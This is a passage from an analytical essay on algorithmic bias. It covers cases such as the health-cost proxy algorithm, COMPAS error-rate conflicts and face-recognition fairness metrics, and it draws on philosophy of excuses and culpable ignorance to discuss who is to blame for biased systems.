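Kleinberg and colleagues offer a way to separate these choices. They imagine an employer who ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. For any way of scoring applicants, D is the average score of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group. Four scores matter:

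- f is the applicant's true productivity.
- g is the outcome that the designer chose to represent productivity.
- h is an estimate of that outcome from the limited inputs the designer chose.
- t is the version of h that the training procedure produced from the available data.

The gap in the final scores is then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

Everything on the right cancels out except D(t), so the equation is always true. It is useful because each bracket corresponds to a decision people made. The first term, D(f), is what remains after accounting for those decisions, and Kleinberg and colleagues call it structural disadvantage. The table below uses invented figures on a 100-point scale, with examples adapted from their paper.

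| Source | Points added | Gap so far | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural disadvantage | 4 | 4 | One group attended schools with less money |
| Choice of outcome | 5 | 9 | The firm measures hours at work instead of work done, which counts against people with more duties at home |
| Choice of inputs | 2 | 11 | The firm records which high school people attended but not how well they did there |
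| Training procedure | 3 | 14 | A manager hired women only if they interviewed badly, so the records understate how well women perform |

In this decomposition, none of the disparity comes from the learning algorithm itself, which supports the view that the fault lies in the data and the specification. But that doesn't excuse the people involved. Kleinberg and colleagues call the humans who build algorithms, and the choices they make, the "Achilles' heel" of the technology. One of those choices is how much effort to put into training. Careless training can produce a screener that hurts one group, and an outsider with the same data could detect this by training a more accurate one.

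The equation is of limited use for assigning blame. It describes the gap in average scores, so errors that cancel out may not show up, and a bracket can be negative. Nobody observes true productivity directly, so an auditor can't calculate the first two terms without a better measure of it than the designer had.

The line between structural disadvantage and the designer's choices isn't always clear either. Suppose women at a firm produce less because their colleagues are hostile. If f means productivity at the firm as it is, the gap counts as structural, even though the firm caused it. If f means productivity under decent treatment, the same gap comes from the designer's choice of outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a predictive algorithm can't show what would happen if the firm treated women better.

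### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen outcome comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial algorithm's training data or objective, so they have to guess why it treats groups differently, but this team had records detailed enough to find the cause.

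According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the study covered 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. The researchers compared Black and white patients whom the algorithm had given the same risk score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

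The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have less access to care. This lower spending led to lower scores for Black patients, so they received less extra help.

The algorithm worked as a predictor of cost, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Reporting its accuracy separately for each group would therefore have revealed nothing wrong if the evaluators also used cost as the correct answer, because a disaggregated evaluation can only find errors relative to the label it uses.

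Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would rise to 46.5% if patients with the same score were equally ill regardless of race. They did not get this figure by retraining the algorithm with a new label.

The researchers also tried new labels. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that they took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

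This is the strongest evidence for the specification-and-data view, because most of the bias disappeared when the target changed. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre, although the manufacturer's national data make it less likely that the hospital was unusual. The new label probably isn't perfect either, because a count of known conditions can understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor and so have fewer diagnoses on record.

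Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that a model is only ever accurate about the variable someone chose for it. A model can predict cost well and illness badly. On this view, the manufacturer did not give up accuracy for fairness, because a label closer to illness makes the system both fairer and more accurate at choosing patients who need help. An insurer drawing up a budget might still have good reason to prefer the cost model.

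### Choosing among finished models

Even after developers settle the data, the target and the inputs, their choice of which trained model to keep can disadvantage a group. They usually train several and keep the one that scores best. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained 50 versions of a model for detecting signs of disease in chest X-rays. All 50 used the same images and settings, and differed only in the random order of the images during training.

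Their overall scores were nearly identical. On the usual measure of how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, which has a maximum of 1, the models differed by at most 0.023 for any one sign of disease. The gaps between men and women varied much more. The share of true cases a model detected differed between the sexes by as much as 29 percentage points, and for one sign of disease the size of this gap varied by 23 points across the 50 models. A developer who kept the model with the best overall score would also be choosing one of these gaps, probably without knowing it.

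Some of this variation may be chance. Forde and colleagues required just over 50 test examples per sex for each sign of disease, and disparities tend to look larger than they are when measured on small groups. The model with the smallest gap on these patients might not have the smallest gap on other patients. Still, the training data can't explain why 50 models trained on the same data differ. Models can also score the same on every test and differ only in use, which is harder to guard against.

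The choice of metric matters too. Forde and colleagues discuss three imaginary models for detecting skin cancer, taken from an earlier survey about fairness:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| B | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Model A has the highest overall accuracy, B has the highest accuracy for the worst-off group, and C has the smallest gap between groups, although it is less accurate than B for every group. Most people in the survey picked A as the fairest. Forde and colleagues argue that if the disease were breast cancer, which is far more common in women, B might be the better choice, because its extra point of accuracy for women could mean fewer missed cancers. That would depend on the false negatives, which none of these three figures shows.

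Someone who blames the data and the specification could answer that the specification should have stated which metric counts. That is reasonable, but "specification" then covers nearly every decision developers make.

### Who wrote the specification

Supporters of the technical-competence view can reply that if the specification includes the data, the target, the inputs, the loss and the metric, then choosing them well is a large part of an engineer's job. Isbell objected to LeCun's tweet for this reason, saying it relieved the designer of thinking about hidden assumptions. Ricardo Prada wrote that dozens of decisions between the idea for PULSE and its publication could have led to a better outcome. One commenter on the blog post about Domingos said that in their job, which involved models outside deep learning, nobody could get away with saying an algorithm was perfect on ideal data they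 knew they didn't have.

PULSE's developers made some of these decisions better than others. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reports that they said they never trained PULSE itself, and that StyleGAN's training photographs were more diverse than a common set of celebrity portraits that is nearly 90% white. But they tested PULSE on a version of those portraits. It always found a matching face in that test, so they had no warning of the problem.

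LeCun suggested that engineers who deploy products should worry about bias more than researchers should, because it does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. The Google researcher David Ha, quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias*, disagreed. He argued that if researchers measure their progress on biased data, their methods will absorb the bias, and telling engineers to retrain on better data won't help much. Menon and colleagues' revised paper supports Ha. They warn that because the celebrity portraits are the accepted benchmark, researchers in the field may not notice bias at all.

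By this stage the two sides agree on most of the facts. The learning procedure worked as intended, the system failed some of the people it was used on, and human choices explain much of the failure. They still disagree about who should answer for those choices, which depends on who wrote the specification and who could have refused it.

In the health-care case, the manufacturer sold a tool for finding patients with complex needs, but the tool predicted their costs. The manufacturer could have changed the target, as it later showed. The hospitals didn't write the specification, but they could have asked what the score measured and declined to use it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians might each have caught the problem, though they weren't equally well placed to do so. A clinician sees one patient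 at a time and can't judge from that how a model performs across a population, a point *Augmentation or erosion* makes about another hospital algorithm.

Several organisations and people made the choices behind PULSE. NVIDIA trained the generator, the Duke team built a search on top of it, and someone else put a public demonstration online. A reader's comment under Synced's article describes how blame for a face recognition system can be passed around. The researcher blames the police for not retraining it, the police blame the company that sold it, and the company blames the researcher. Each can truthfully say that part of the specification came from somebody else. This is a good defence for someone who had no say in the specification and no way to object, but a poor one for anyone who could have changed or refused it.

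Sometimes the only remedy is to refuse to build the system. In The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng imagines a system that sets interest rates for payday loans, which are small, short-term loans to people on low incomes. In California, a lender could charge 459% interest on a 14-day loan of $100. Ng supposes that the data are unbiased and the model doesn't discriminate against anyone. The system would still particularly harm Black Americans, who use these loans more than others do. Its engineers could meet every requirement in the specification, and no change to the data or the loss function would prevent the harm.

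## The argument that deciding what counts as failure is a social question

Andrew Ng's imaginary payday-loan system would harm people while meeting every requirement, so anyone who calls it a failure needs a standard from outside the specification. On the social-bias view, nearly every system that makes decisions about people has to be judged by such a standard. People, rather than the data, determine which errors matter most, which measure of success to use and which groups to check. Their answers tend to follow how their society already treats each group, even if no one involved is prejudiced.

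### Errors that count the same but harm differently

In July 2015 Google Photos' image-labelling system labelled a Black man and a friend as gorillas. Yonatan Zunger, then technical leader for Google's social products, including Photos, wrote about the case two years later, in an account that Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* quotes at length. According to Zunger, the system often misidentified white people too, perhaps as dogs or seals. A seal label and a gorilla label count equally as errors. But racists have long dehumanised Black people by comparing them to apes, which made this mistake grave, whereas "misidentifying someone's toddler as a seal would just be funny".

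Commenters on an online forum later argued over how much this account proves. A sceptic pointed out that Zunger had published no pictures or counts, and that his description would still be true if the system had mislabelled a thousand Black people for every white person. The sceptic also thought that white users would have posted such labels, and that Google's press office would have been glad to mention them. A defender of the account replied that journalists ignore stories like this, and that the original complaint also rested on one user's screenshot. The sceptic then found that Zunger had mentioned the seals on Twitter during the 2015 row, so the story wasn't a later invention.

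Zunger's account is reasonable evidence that the system sometimes gave white people animal labels, but not that it did so as often. Even if the system had mislabelled both groups at the same rate, the two mistakes would not have been equally harmful.

Sometimes there is no error to count. In 2016 a high school student, Kabir Alli, searched Google Images for "three white teenagers" and got stock photographs, while a search for "three black teenagers" brought up news stories about arrests. According to Zunger, the results matched the way people used those phrases online, so the search engine had not mislabelled anything.

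The harm of an error also depends on what people do with it. A false match in a photo album puts a stranger in the wrong folder. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 2012 and 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers whom face recognition had wrongly flagged as shoplifters, and one false match led to a search of an 11-year-old girl. The false alarms disproportionately affected customers in non-white neighbourhoods. Equal error rates wouldn't necessarily prevent this disparity, because using a system more in some neighbourhoods leads to more false accusations there.

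### Writing severity into the specification

Supporters of the technical-competence view can reply that engineers know how to handle errors of unequal severity. They assign a cost to each kind of error and have the system pick the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a picture shows a gorilla with probability p and a person with probability 1 − p. If leaving a real gorilla unlabelled costs 1 and calling a person a gorilla costs C, the system should apply the label only when

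(1 − p) × C < p, which means p > C/(C + 1)

The system has to be just over 50% sure when C = 1 and more than 99.9% sure when C = 1,000. For the seal label, C = 2 might be enough, which sets the threshold at 67%. Google's own solution was equivalent to making C infinite. In January 2018 the company admitted that it had found no way to stop the mistake, and it had instead removed the ability to search for certain primates.

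This reply is right about the mechanism, provided that the model's confidence is reliable for Black faces too. But the figure of 1,000 comes from the history of racism, not from the photographs. Somebody has to know that history and think of the error in advance, and by Zunger's account nobody at Google had done so.

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) draws on a 1959 paper about public administration by Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract, and that they find out what they prefer only by choosing between concrete policies. If he is right, developers can't expect to write a complete table of how serious each error is before they have seen what the system does. They can revise the table afterwards, which is how most safety rules develop, but by then the first instance of each error has already harmed someone.

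### The conflict behind the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and some judges use the scores in bail decisions. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, treating 5 and above as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but rated high risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
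| Rearrested, but rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, its developer, answered that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Both sides' figures were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained how that was possible.

The explanation needs two more quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that goes on to reoffend. Precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do. Writing FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, Chouldechova's identity is

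FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. A system correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the people who reoffend, and for each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The wrong flags all fall on people who don't reoffend, and for each of those people there are p/(1 − p) who do. If PPV and FNR stay the same, a higher base rate therefore means more wrong flags spread over fewer people.

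Take two groups of 3,000 people, and a system with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,050 | 630 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 420 |
| People who don't reoffend | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

Nobody has treated the groups differently, yet a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. The developer could lower that group's false positive rate to 20%, but only by changing its precision or its false negative rate. If precision stays at 0.6, the system must miss 70% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 30%. If the false negative rate stays at 0.3, precision in the first group rises to about 78%, so a flag indicates a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

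In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Putting ProPublica's error rates into the identity gives a precision of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones, close to what Northpointe said. Chouldechova also found a considerable imbalance at a much higher cutoff for high risk than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

The imbalance can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer penalty. If the difference were 10 months, ProPublica's rates would mean that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had served about two months more on average than white defendants.

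### What a perfect predictor would change

A perfect predictor flags every reoffender and nobody else. Its precision is 1, so the middle term of the identity is zero, and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Smaller improvements also help. With a precision of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rates of the two groups in the example fall to 10% and 4.3%. This supports the technical-competence view, because the conflict exists only to the extent that the system makes mistakes.

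But even a perfect predictor would predict only the recorded outcome. COMPAS's developers had records of arrests, not crimes. Zunger makes a similar point about convictions, arguing that the program was trained to predict who was likely to be convicted, then used to predict who was likely to commit a crime. As Mind Matters notes, Black Americans were more likely than others to be stopped, charged and convicted, so they entered the records at a higher rate. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore come from policing. A program that predicted every rearrest correctly would reproduce that part of the difference and show no errors.

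### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that there is no real dilemma because equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. Long imagines the organisers of a caving trip who must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but can only measure people's strides. A given stride indicates the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman. Since more men are tall, the organisers might wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would have fitted (50%) and 20 of the 100 women (20%), even though the test doesn't overestimate men's height. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women with strides they would accept in a man, although both are equally likely to be too tall.

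Requiring equal false positive rates from COMPAS would mean jailing some white defendants at scores that let Black defendants go free. Long also considers a city that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher bar for Black applicants, which makes the rule look even less like a principle of fairness. For Long, fairness instead depends on whether a score means the same thing for everyone, a property called calibration, and whether the threshold for action gives proper weight to the interests of people who might be wrongly affected. Long adds that this does not justify how courts use COMPAS.

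Long is right that a gap in false positive rates doesn't show that a program rates two people differently because of their race. It is harder to accept that the gap is irrelevant, because it shows how the burden of mistakes is divided between groups, and courts could reduce that burden for everyone by detaining fewer people. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook Narayanan co-wrote, treats a gap in error rates as a meaningful warning that the whole process may be discriminatory, but doesn't treat closing the gap as a requirement in itself.

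Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, give another reason not to infer prejudice. In their view, a prejudiced agent must be able to consider alternatives, judge them against norms, choose on that basis and act deliberately. None of the AI systems that people accuse of bias can do all this. They suggest using "bias" as a technical term for both people and machines, and reserving "prejudice" for people.

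The reply that conflicting measures call for an explicit choice, not a charge of prejudice, works against anyone who bases that charge on error rates alone. But it also concedes much of the social-bias view, because someone has to decide whether unequal error rates or unequal precision is worse. The identity shows only that they can't avoid deciding. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Even Long's solution, which keeps only one measure, depends on a moral argument about what we owe to people who may suffer from our mistakes.

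### Face-recognition measures that disagree

Fairness measures can also disagree when no theorem rules out satisfying them together. Suppose one face-recognition system mistakes two strangers for the same person in 1% of comparisons in one group and 3% in another, while a second system does so in 30% and 36%. The first system looks fairer if we measure the difference between the groups' error rates (2 points against 6), but the second looks fairer if we measure the ratio (1.2 against 3).

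Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They asked openly available AI models that handle text and images to rate how likely two face pictures were to show the same person, and compared the results across four ethnic groups. These are some of the results on one of their two datasets. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The Gini coefficient measures relative inequality, with 0 meaning all groups have the same false match rate.

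| Model | Equal error rate | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 0.092 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 0.059 |

FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model and had the smallest absolute gap between groups, 2 percentage points. But a buyer who went by the Gini coefficient would prefer Qwen2-VL-2B, whose accuracy was close to chance. Öztürk and colleagues write that poor models can appear fair because their error rates are uniformly high.

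The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness measures for face recognition. They concluded that no single measure is reliable, as Sanon (2026) reports in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* adds that the right choice depends on the type of bias being assessed. Evaluators must also choose how to combine results for many subgroups into one figure. In *Beyond base metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) consider this step overlooked.

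*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness measures conflict, and reports high values for two face-recognition models. These values are weak evidence of conflict. The paper groups people by the first letter of their names, such as A to F, rather than by demographic. In the only group results it prints, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index seems to compare the raw rankings without accounting for high accuracy being good and a high error rate being bad, which would make measures that agree appear to conflict.

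Most of these conflicts are milder than the one over COMPAS. An evaluator who publishes every group's error rates lets readers calculate whichever summary they like. The international standard for such tests, issued in 2024, calls for differences and ratios by group but doesn't prescribe a single measure. That is enough for a researcher, but a certifier has to pass or fail a product and so has to say how large a gap is acceptable.

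### Which groups get overlooked

In the PULSE dispute, Timnit Gebru answered Yann LeCun by pointing to a tutorial that Gebru had given at a leading computer vision conference. VentureBeat quotes its main message as "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." Gebru argued that fairness is also about society, and that engineers and scientists can't avoid the subject. In the tutorial, Gebru also urged researchers to understand how widely others use their technology to marginalise people. Balancing the training photographs might have produced a better portrait of Obama, but it wouldn't have addressed why the photographs were unbalanced to begin with, or what people would do with a tool that worked.

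A system that learns from averages does worst on whatever is rare, which is a simpler explanation for why minorities get overlooked. But groups that are rare in a dataset are often not rare in the world. Women are half the population, yet they made up about 6% of the patients in the veterans' records used to build the kidney model. Stinson attributes the lack of women and minorities in face datasets to systemic causes, such as the make-up of computer science departments and the places where research opportunities are concentrated. Mind Matters quotes a similar explanation for the gorilla label, which blames a largely white and Asian workforce for failing to foresee it. At the time of that report, 2.5% of Google's workers were Black. This suggests that the make-up of the workforce may have mattered, but nobody has shown that a different team would have caught the error.

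The pattern also has exceptions. In the study by Öztürk and colleagues, white faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight working models on one dataset. Web forms reject people whose houses have names but no numbers, and these people aren't an oppressed group either. The claim that overlooked groups are not a random selection therefore describes a tendency, and a developer can't use it to predict which group a particular system will fail.

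Stinson's example of the Toronto schools, which filled their online classes in alphabetical order, shows how a rule can single out a group without a dataset. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people, so the rule was about nine times as likely to put an Asian pupil at the end of the queue as a white pupil. LeCun's remedy of fixing the data would not help here, because the pupils' surnames are not errors to correct. Stinson also recalls supervising an exam in a hall assigned to the last alphabetical section, where all but one of the roughly 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. That sorting harmed nobody, because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

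The schools could have removed the racial pattern by drawing lots, as an engineer might point out, and that is a good reply to anyone who thinks such cases can't be fixed. But the same number of children would still have waited two weeks, because the boards hadn't hired enough teachers.

### Whether the algorithm is the right thing to judge

Narayanan generalises this point, arguing that we should judge the fairness of the whole institution rather than the algorithm alone, because people deal with all of it: the software, the officials who use it, the rules for appeal and the policy behind them. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, Narayanan argues, people would still have reason to object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge, and to the effect on communities where many people are already in prison.

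The best evidence for this claim comes from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones. A study that Narayanan cites traced the difference to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the scores alone could not have found this cause.

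Employers use automated games and video interviews to screen applicants mainly for jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who design them. Narayanan considers it demeaning to make applicants perform for a machine that may not measure anything relevant. The burden falls on people with lower incomes, but a fairness measure that looks at one system at a time can't detect it, because everyone that system assesses goes through the same process.

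Some disputes are about how much an organisation owes. A 2016 investigation looked at the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, and found that a Black resident's chance of living in one was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan suspects that the choice reflected segregation and income differences, and asks how far a company must make up for past injustice and who gets to decide. Narayanan thinks the answer has to come from democratic politics rather than a better definition of fairness.

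A defender of the technical-competence view can accept nearly all of this and widen the system under test to include the judges and the appeals process. That works for Kentucky, where researchers could measure the failure once they looked at the right unit, but not for Amazon's delivery areas, where the disagreement is about the standard itself. It can still make sense to judge an algorithm on its own, as when a face-recognition model fails on darker skin in every police force that uses it. Narayanan accepts that in a small number of cases the problem is a discriminatory algorithm.

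### Whether moral language slows repair

The remaining reply, which Stewart Baker made about face recognition, is that moral accusations delay the technical work. Bridewell and colleagues give a more careful version. They distinguish three sources of anger in these disputes. Some people object to talk that treats software as a person. Others object to a machine without a conscience making decisions that ought to weigh on someone's conscience. People affected by the decisions are angry at their loss of power, like a loan applicant whose bank officer says nothing can be done. Bridewell and colleagues also warn that talking as if programs had beliefs or intentions can mislead the public, and that the heated arguments that result can interfere with the work.

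But on the evidence here, the claim that moral language slows repair fails. The paper offers its account of the anger as a conjecture and names no repair that anger delayed. It also recommends audits for social bias, so it does not advise leaving the subject alone. In the cases Narayanan lists, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas, and Facebook altered how it delivers advertisements. According to Narayanan, none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

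A related and better-supported worry is that focusing on discrimination can lead people to fix the wrong problem. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background of the same recording sharply raised the applicant's score. A bias audit could find equal scores for men and women and still miss this flaw.

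## Whether good intentions excuse the designer

The developers in these cases nearly always meant well. Amsterdam's data scientists worked hard to treat applicants fairly, and nobody suggests that the PULSE team wanted its model to depict Barack Obama as a white man. The developers' critics and defenders often treat three questions as one: whether the system failed, whether what happened to people was wrong, and whether anyone is to blame.

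### Failure, wrong and blame

The answers can differ within a single case. In 2020 the UK cancelled its university entrance exams because of COVID-19, and officials used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had given. According to Stinson, the aim was to bring results down to the level of earlier years. But the model followed each school's record so closely that no pupil could get a top grade at a school that had never produced one. Grades at private schools rose on average, while those at state schools in poor areas fell. Some pupils dropped from the top grade to a C and lost places at elite universities.

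The model may have kept overall results steady, but it failed to assess individual pupils. It was wrong for pupils to lose a university place because of how earlier pupils at their school had done, whatever anyone intended. It is less clear who deserves blame. Stinson thinks it was reasonable to consider a school's record, but faults how strictly the model applied that record to individuals.

Stinson sorts such cases by location, meaning the stage at which the bias entered the system, and by the responsibility of the people involved.

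| Case | Where the bias entered | How the people involved behaved |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 paper claimed to predict criminality from faces | Choice of problem | Negligently, in Stinson's view, because the shameful history of such research is well documented |
| Face datasets contained few women and Black people | Data collection | Perhaps blamelessly as individuals, because the causes were systemic |
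| YouTube's recommendations favoured watch time and clicks | Choice of objective | Apparently without foreseeing that this might radicalise viewers, though there is evidence that they were slow to act once they knew |
| Toronto schools filled online classes alphabetically | Use of a harmless rule to share out scarce teachers | Without foreseeing the harm, and it is hard to say whether they should have |

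Good intentions don't make a bad outcome acceptable or a broken model work. If a malicious team and a well-meaning team had written the same grading model, the same pupils would have lost the same university places. Malice can make a wrong worse, because the victims of deliberate discrimination suffer an insult as well as a loss.

### Excuses and justifications

In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin (1961) distinguished justifications, which deny that an accused person's action was wrong, from excuses, which deny that the person was responsible for it. Suppose a hospital relied on a pulse oximeter that is less accurate on dark skin. The hospital could justify this by arguing that in an emergency an imperfect reading was better than none, or excuse it by arguing that the manufacturer had hidden the problem.

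Good intentions don't show that the outcome was acceptable. As an excuse, they rule out only malice, so the developer usually has to plead ignorance as well. Talbert (2013) gives the example of a doctor who chooses the wrong treatment while believing it to be the best care available. The doctor may avoid blame, depending partly on whether the mistaken belief was the doctor's own fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of before we can blame them: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. In its example, John presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. A developer who releases a model without knowing that it misses illness in women is in a similar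 position.

Philosophers disagree about how specific the awareness of consequences has to be. Some think John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough if he believed that somebody might get hurt. The choice between these views matters for developers because anyone trained in machine learning knows that a model will make errors and that a good average can hide a group on which it does badly, but few developers know in advance which group that will be.

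### Negligence and recklessness

People can also be responsible for harm they never intended. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Douglas (2003) borrows two categories from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of such a risk when you should have been aware of it. Suppose you burn the brush off a field in a dry summer, meaning only to clear it, and the fire spreads to your neighbour's land. You were reckless if you saw the danger and went ahead anyway, and negligent if you never thought about how to control the fire.

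Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the reason for taking it. Douglas contrasts a driver who speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital with one who does so for fun. Judging whether someone was negligent also requires deciding how much foresight to expect, usually by imagining what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to most people. Scientists routinely discuss the risks and implications of their work with one another, so we can find out what a scientist should have foreseen.

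Douglas also argues that researchers can't leave such matters to others. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Science has no such arrangement. Outsiders can't see many of the risky choices in a researcher's methods, so if researchers don't think about the consequences, probably nobody will. Researchers could let outsiders supervise these choices, but they would lose much of their freedom to run their own research. So even if Yann LeCun is right that engineers who deploy products should worry about bias more than researchers do, researchers still have to worry about it.

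### Ignorance that is someone's own fault

Most philosophers accept that ignorance is a full excuse only if the person was not to blame for being ignorant. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard resuscitation. The infant dies, but would have lived if Anne had used the version designed for infants. She doesn't know that version because she slipped out of her training for ten minutes to smoke, aware that she might miss something important.

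The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act like Anne's smoking break a "benighting act" and the later mistake an "unwitting wrongful act". Anne is plainly to blame for leaving the training. In *Culpable Ignorance*, Smith (1983) examined whether someone in Anne's position is also to blame for the later mistake, and gave three possible answers: the ignorance is no excuse, a partial excuse or a full excuse.

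The best argument for a full excuse is that Anne was doing her best to save the child. She had a bad motive for taking the smoking break, but not for attempting the rescue. Smith concluded that anyone who also blames Anne for the death must accept that luck affects how much blame a person deserves, because another trainee might skip the same ten minutes and never meet a drowning infant. Smith now thinks that even an appeal to luck doesn't fully support blaming her for the death. Goodrich defends a partial excuse. He argues that the wrongness of an act can be enough to make someone blameworthy, and that motives matter because they can excuse the person. On his view, judging whether Anne's excuse is good enough can involve more than the rescue.

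Skipping a test on a subgroup is like Anne's smoking break. Under all three answers, we can blame a developer who knew that the test mattered and skipped it. The answers differ over whether the developer deserves more blame if the model then harms someone. Suppose two developers skip the same test, and one model harms someone while the other works for everybody. If ignorance fully excuses the later harm, the two developers are equally to blame, and the amount of harm is a poor guide to how badly either behaved.

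A more radical argument could excuse nearly everyone. It holds that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for an earlier act that caused the ignorance. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew it was wrong, or if their ignorance at the time came from a still earlier act for which they were to blame, and so on. Blame therefore requires that they knowingly did wrong at some point, and they may never have done so. A developer who never thought about subgroups could escape blame altogether.

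According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reply that people can be responsible for what they know but aren't thinking about. A babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy. If blame required conscious awareness, people could also avoid it by not thinking about the subject. Yates (2025) challenges a different step in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, arguing that blame for acting in ignorance need not always depend on blame for the ignorance itself.

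The babysitter reply works well against trained developers, who have learned that averages can mislead. It is less convincing against someone without that training, such as an office manager who buys a screening tool.

### One developer at three moments

Suppose Ana builds a model for a hospital's telephone advice line. The model analyzes the audio of calls to identify callers who need an urgent call back from a nurse. In a typical month, 500 callers need one, including 50 with a strong foreign accent. The model misses 15 of those 50 (30%) and 18 of the other 450 (4%), so it misses 6.6% overall. Ana wants every patient to get help. Her motives and these error rates stay the same in what follows.

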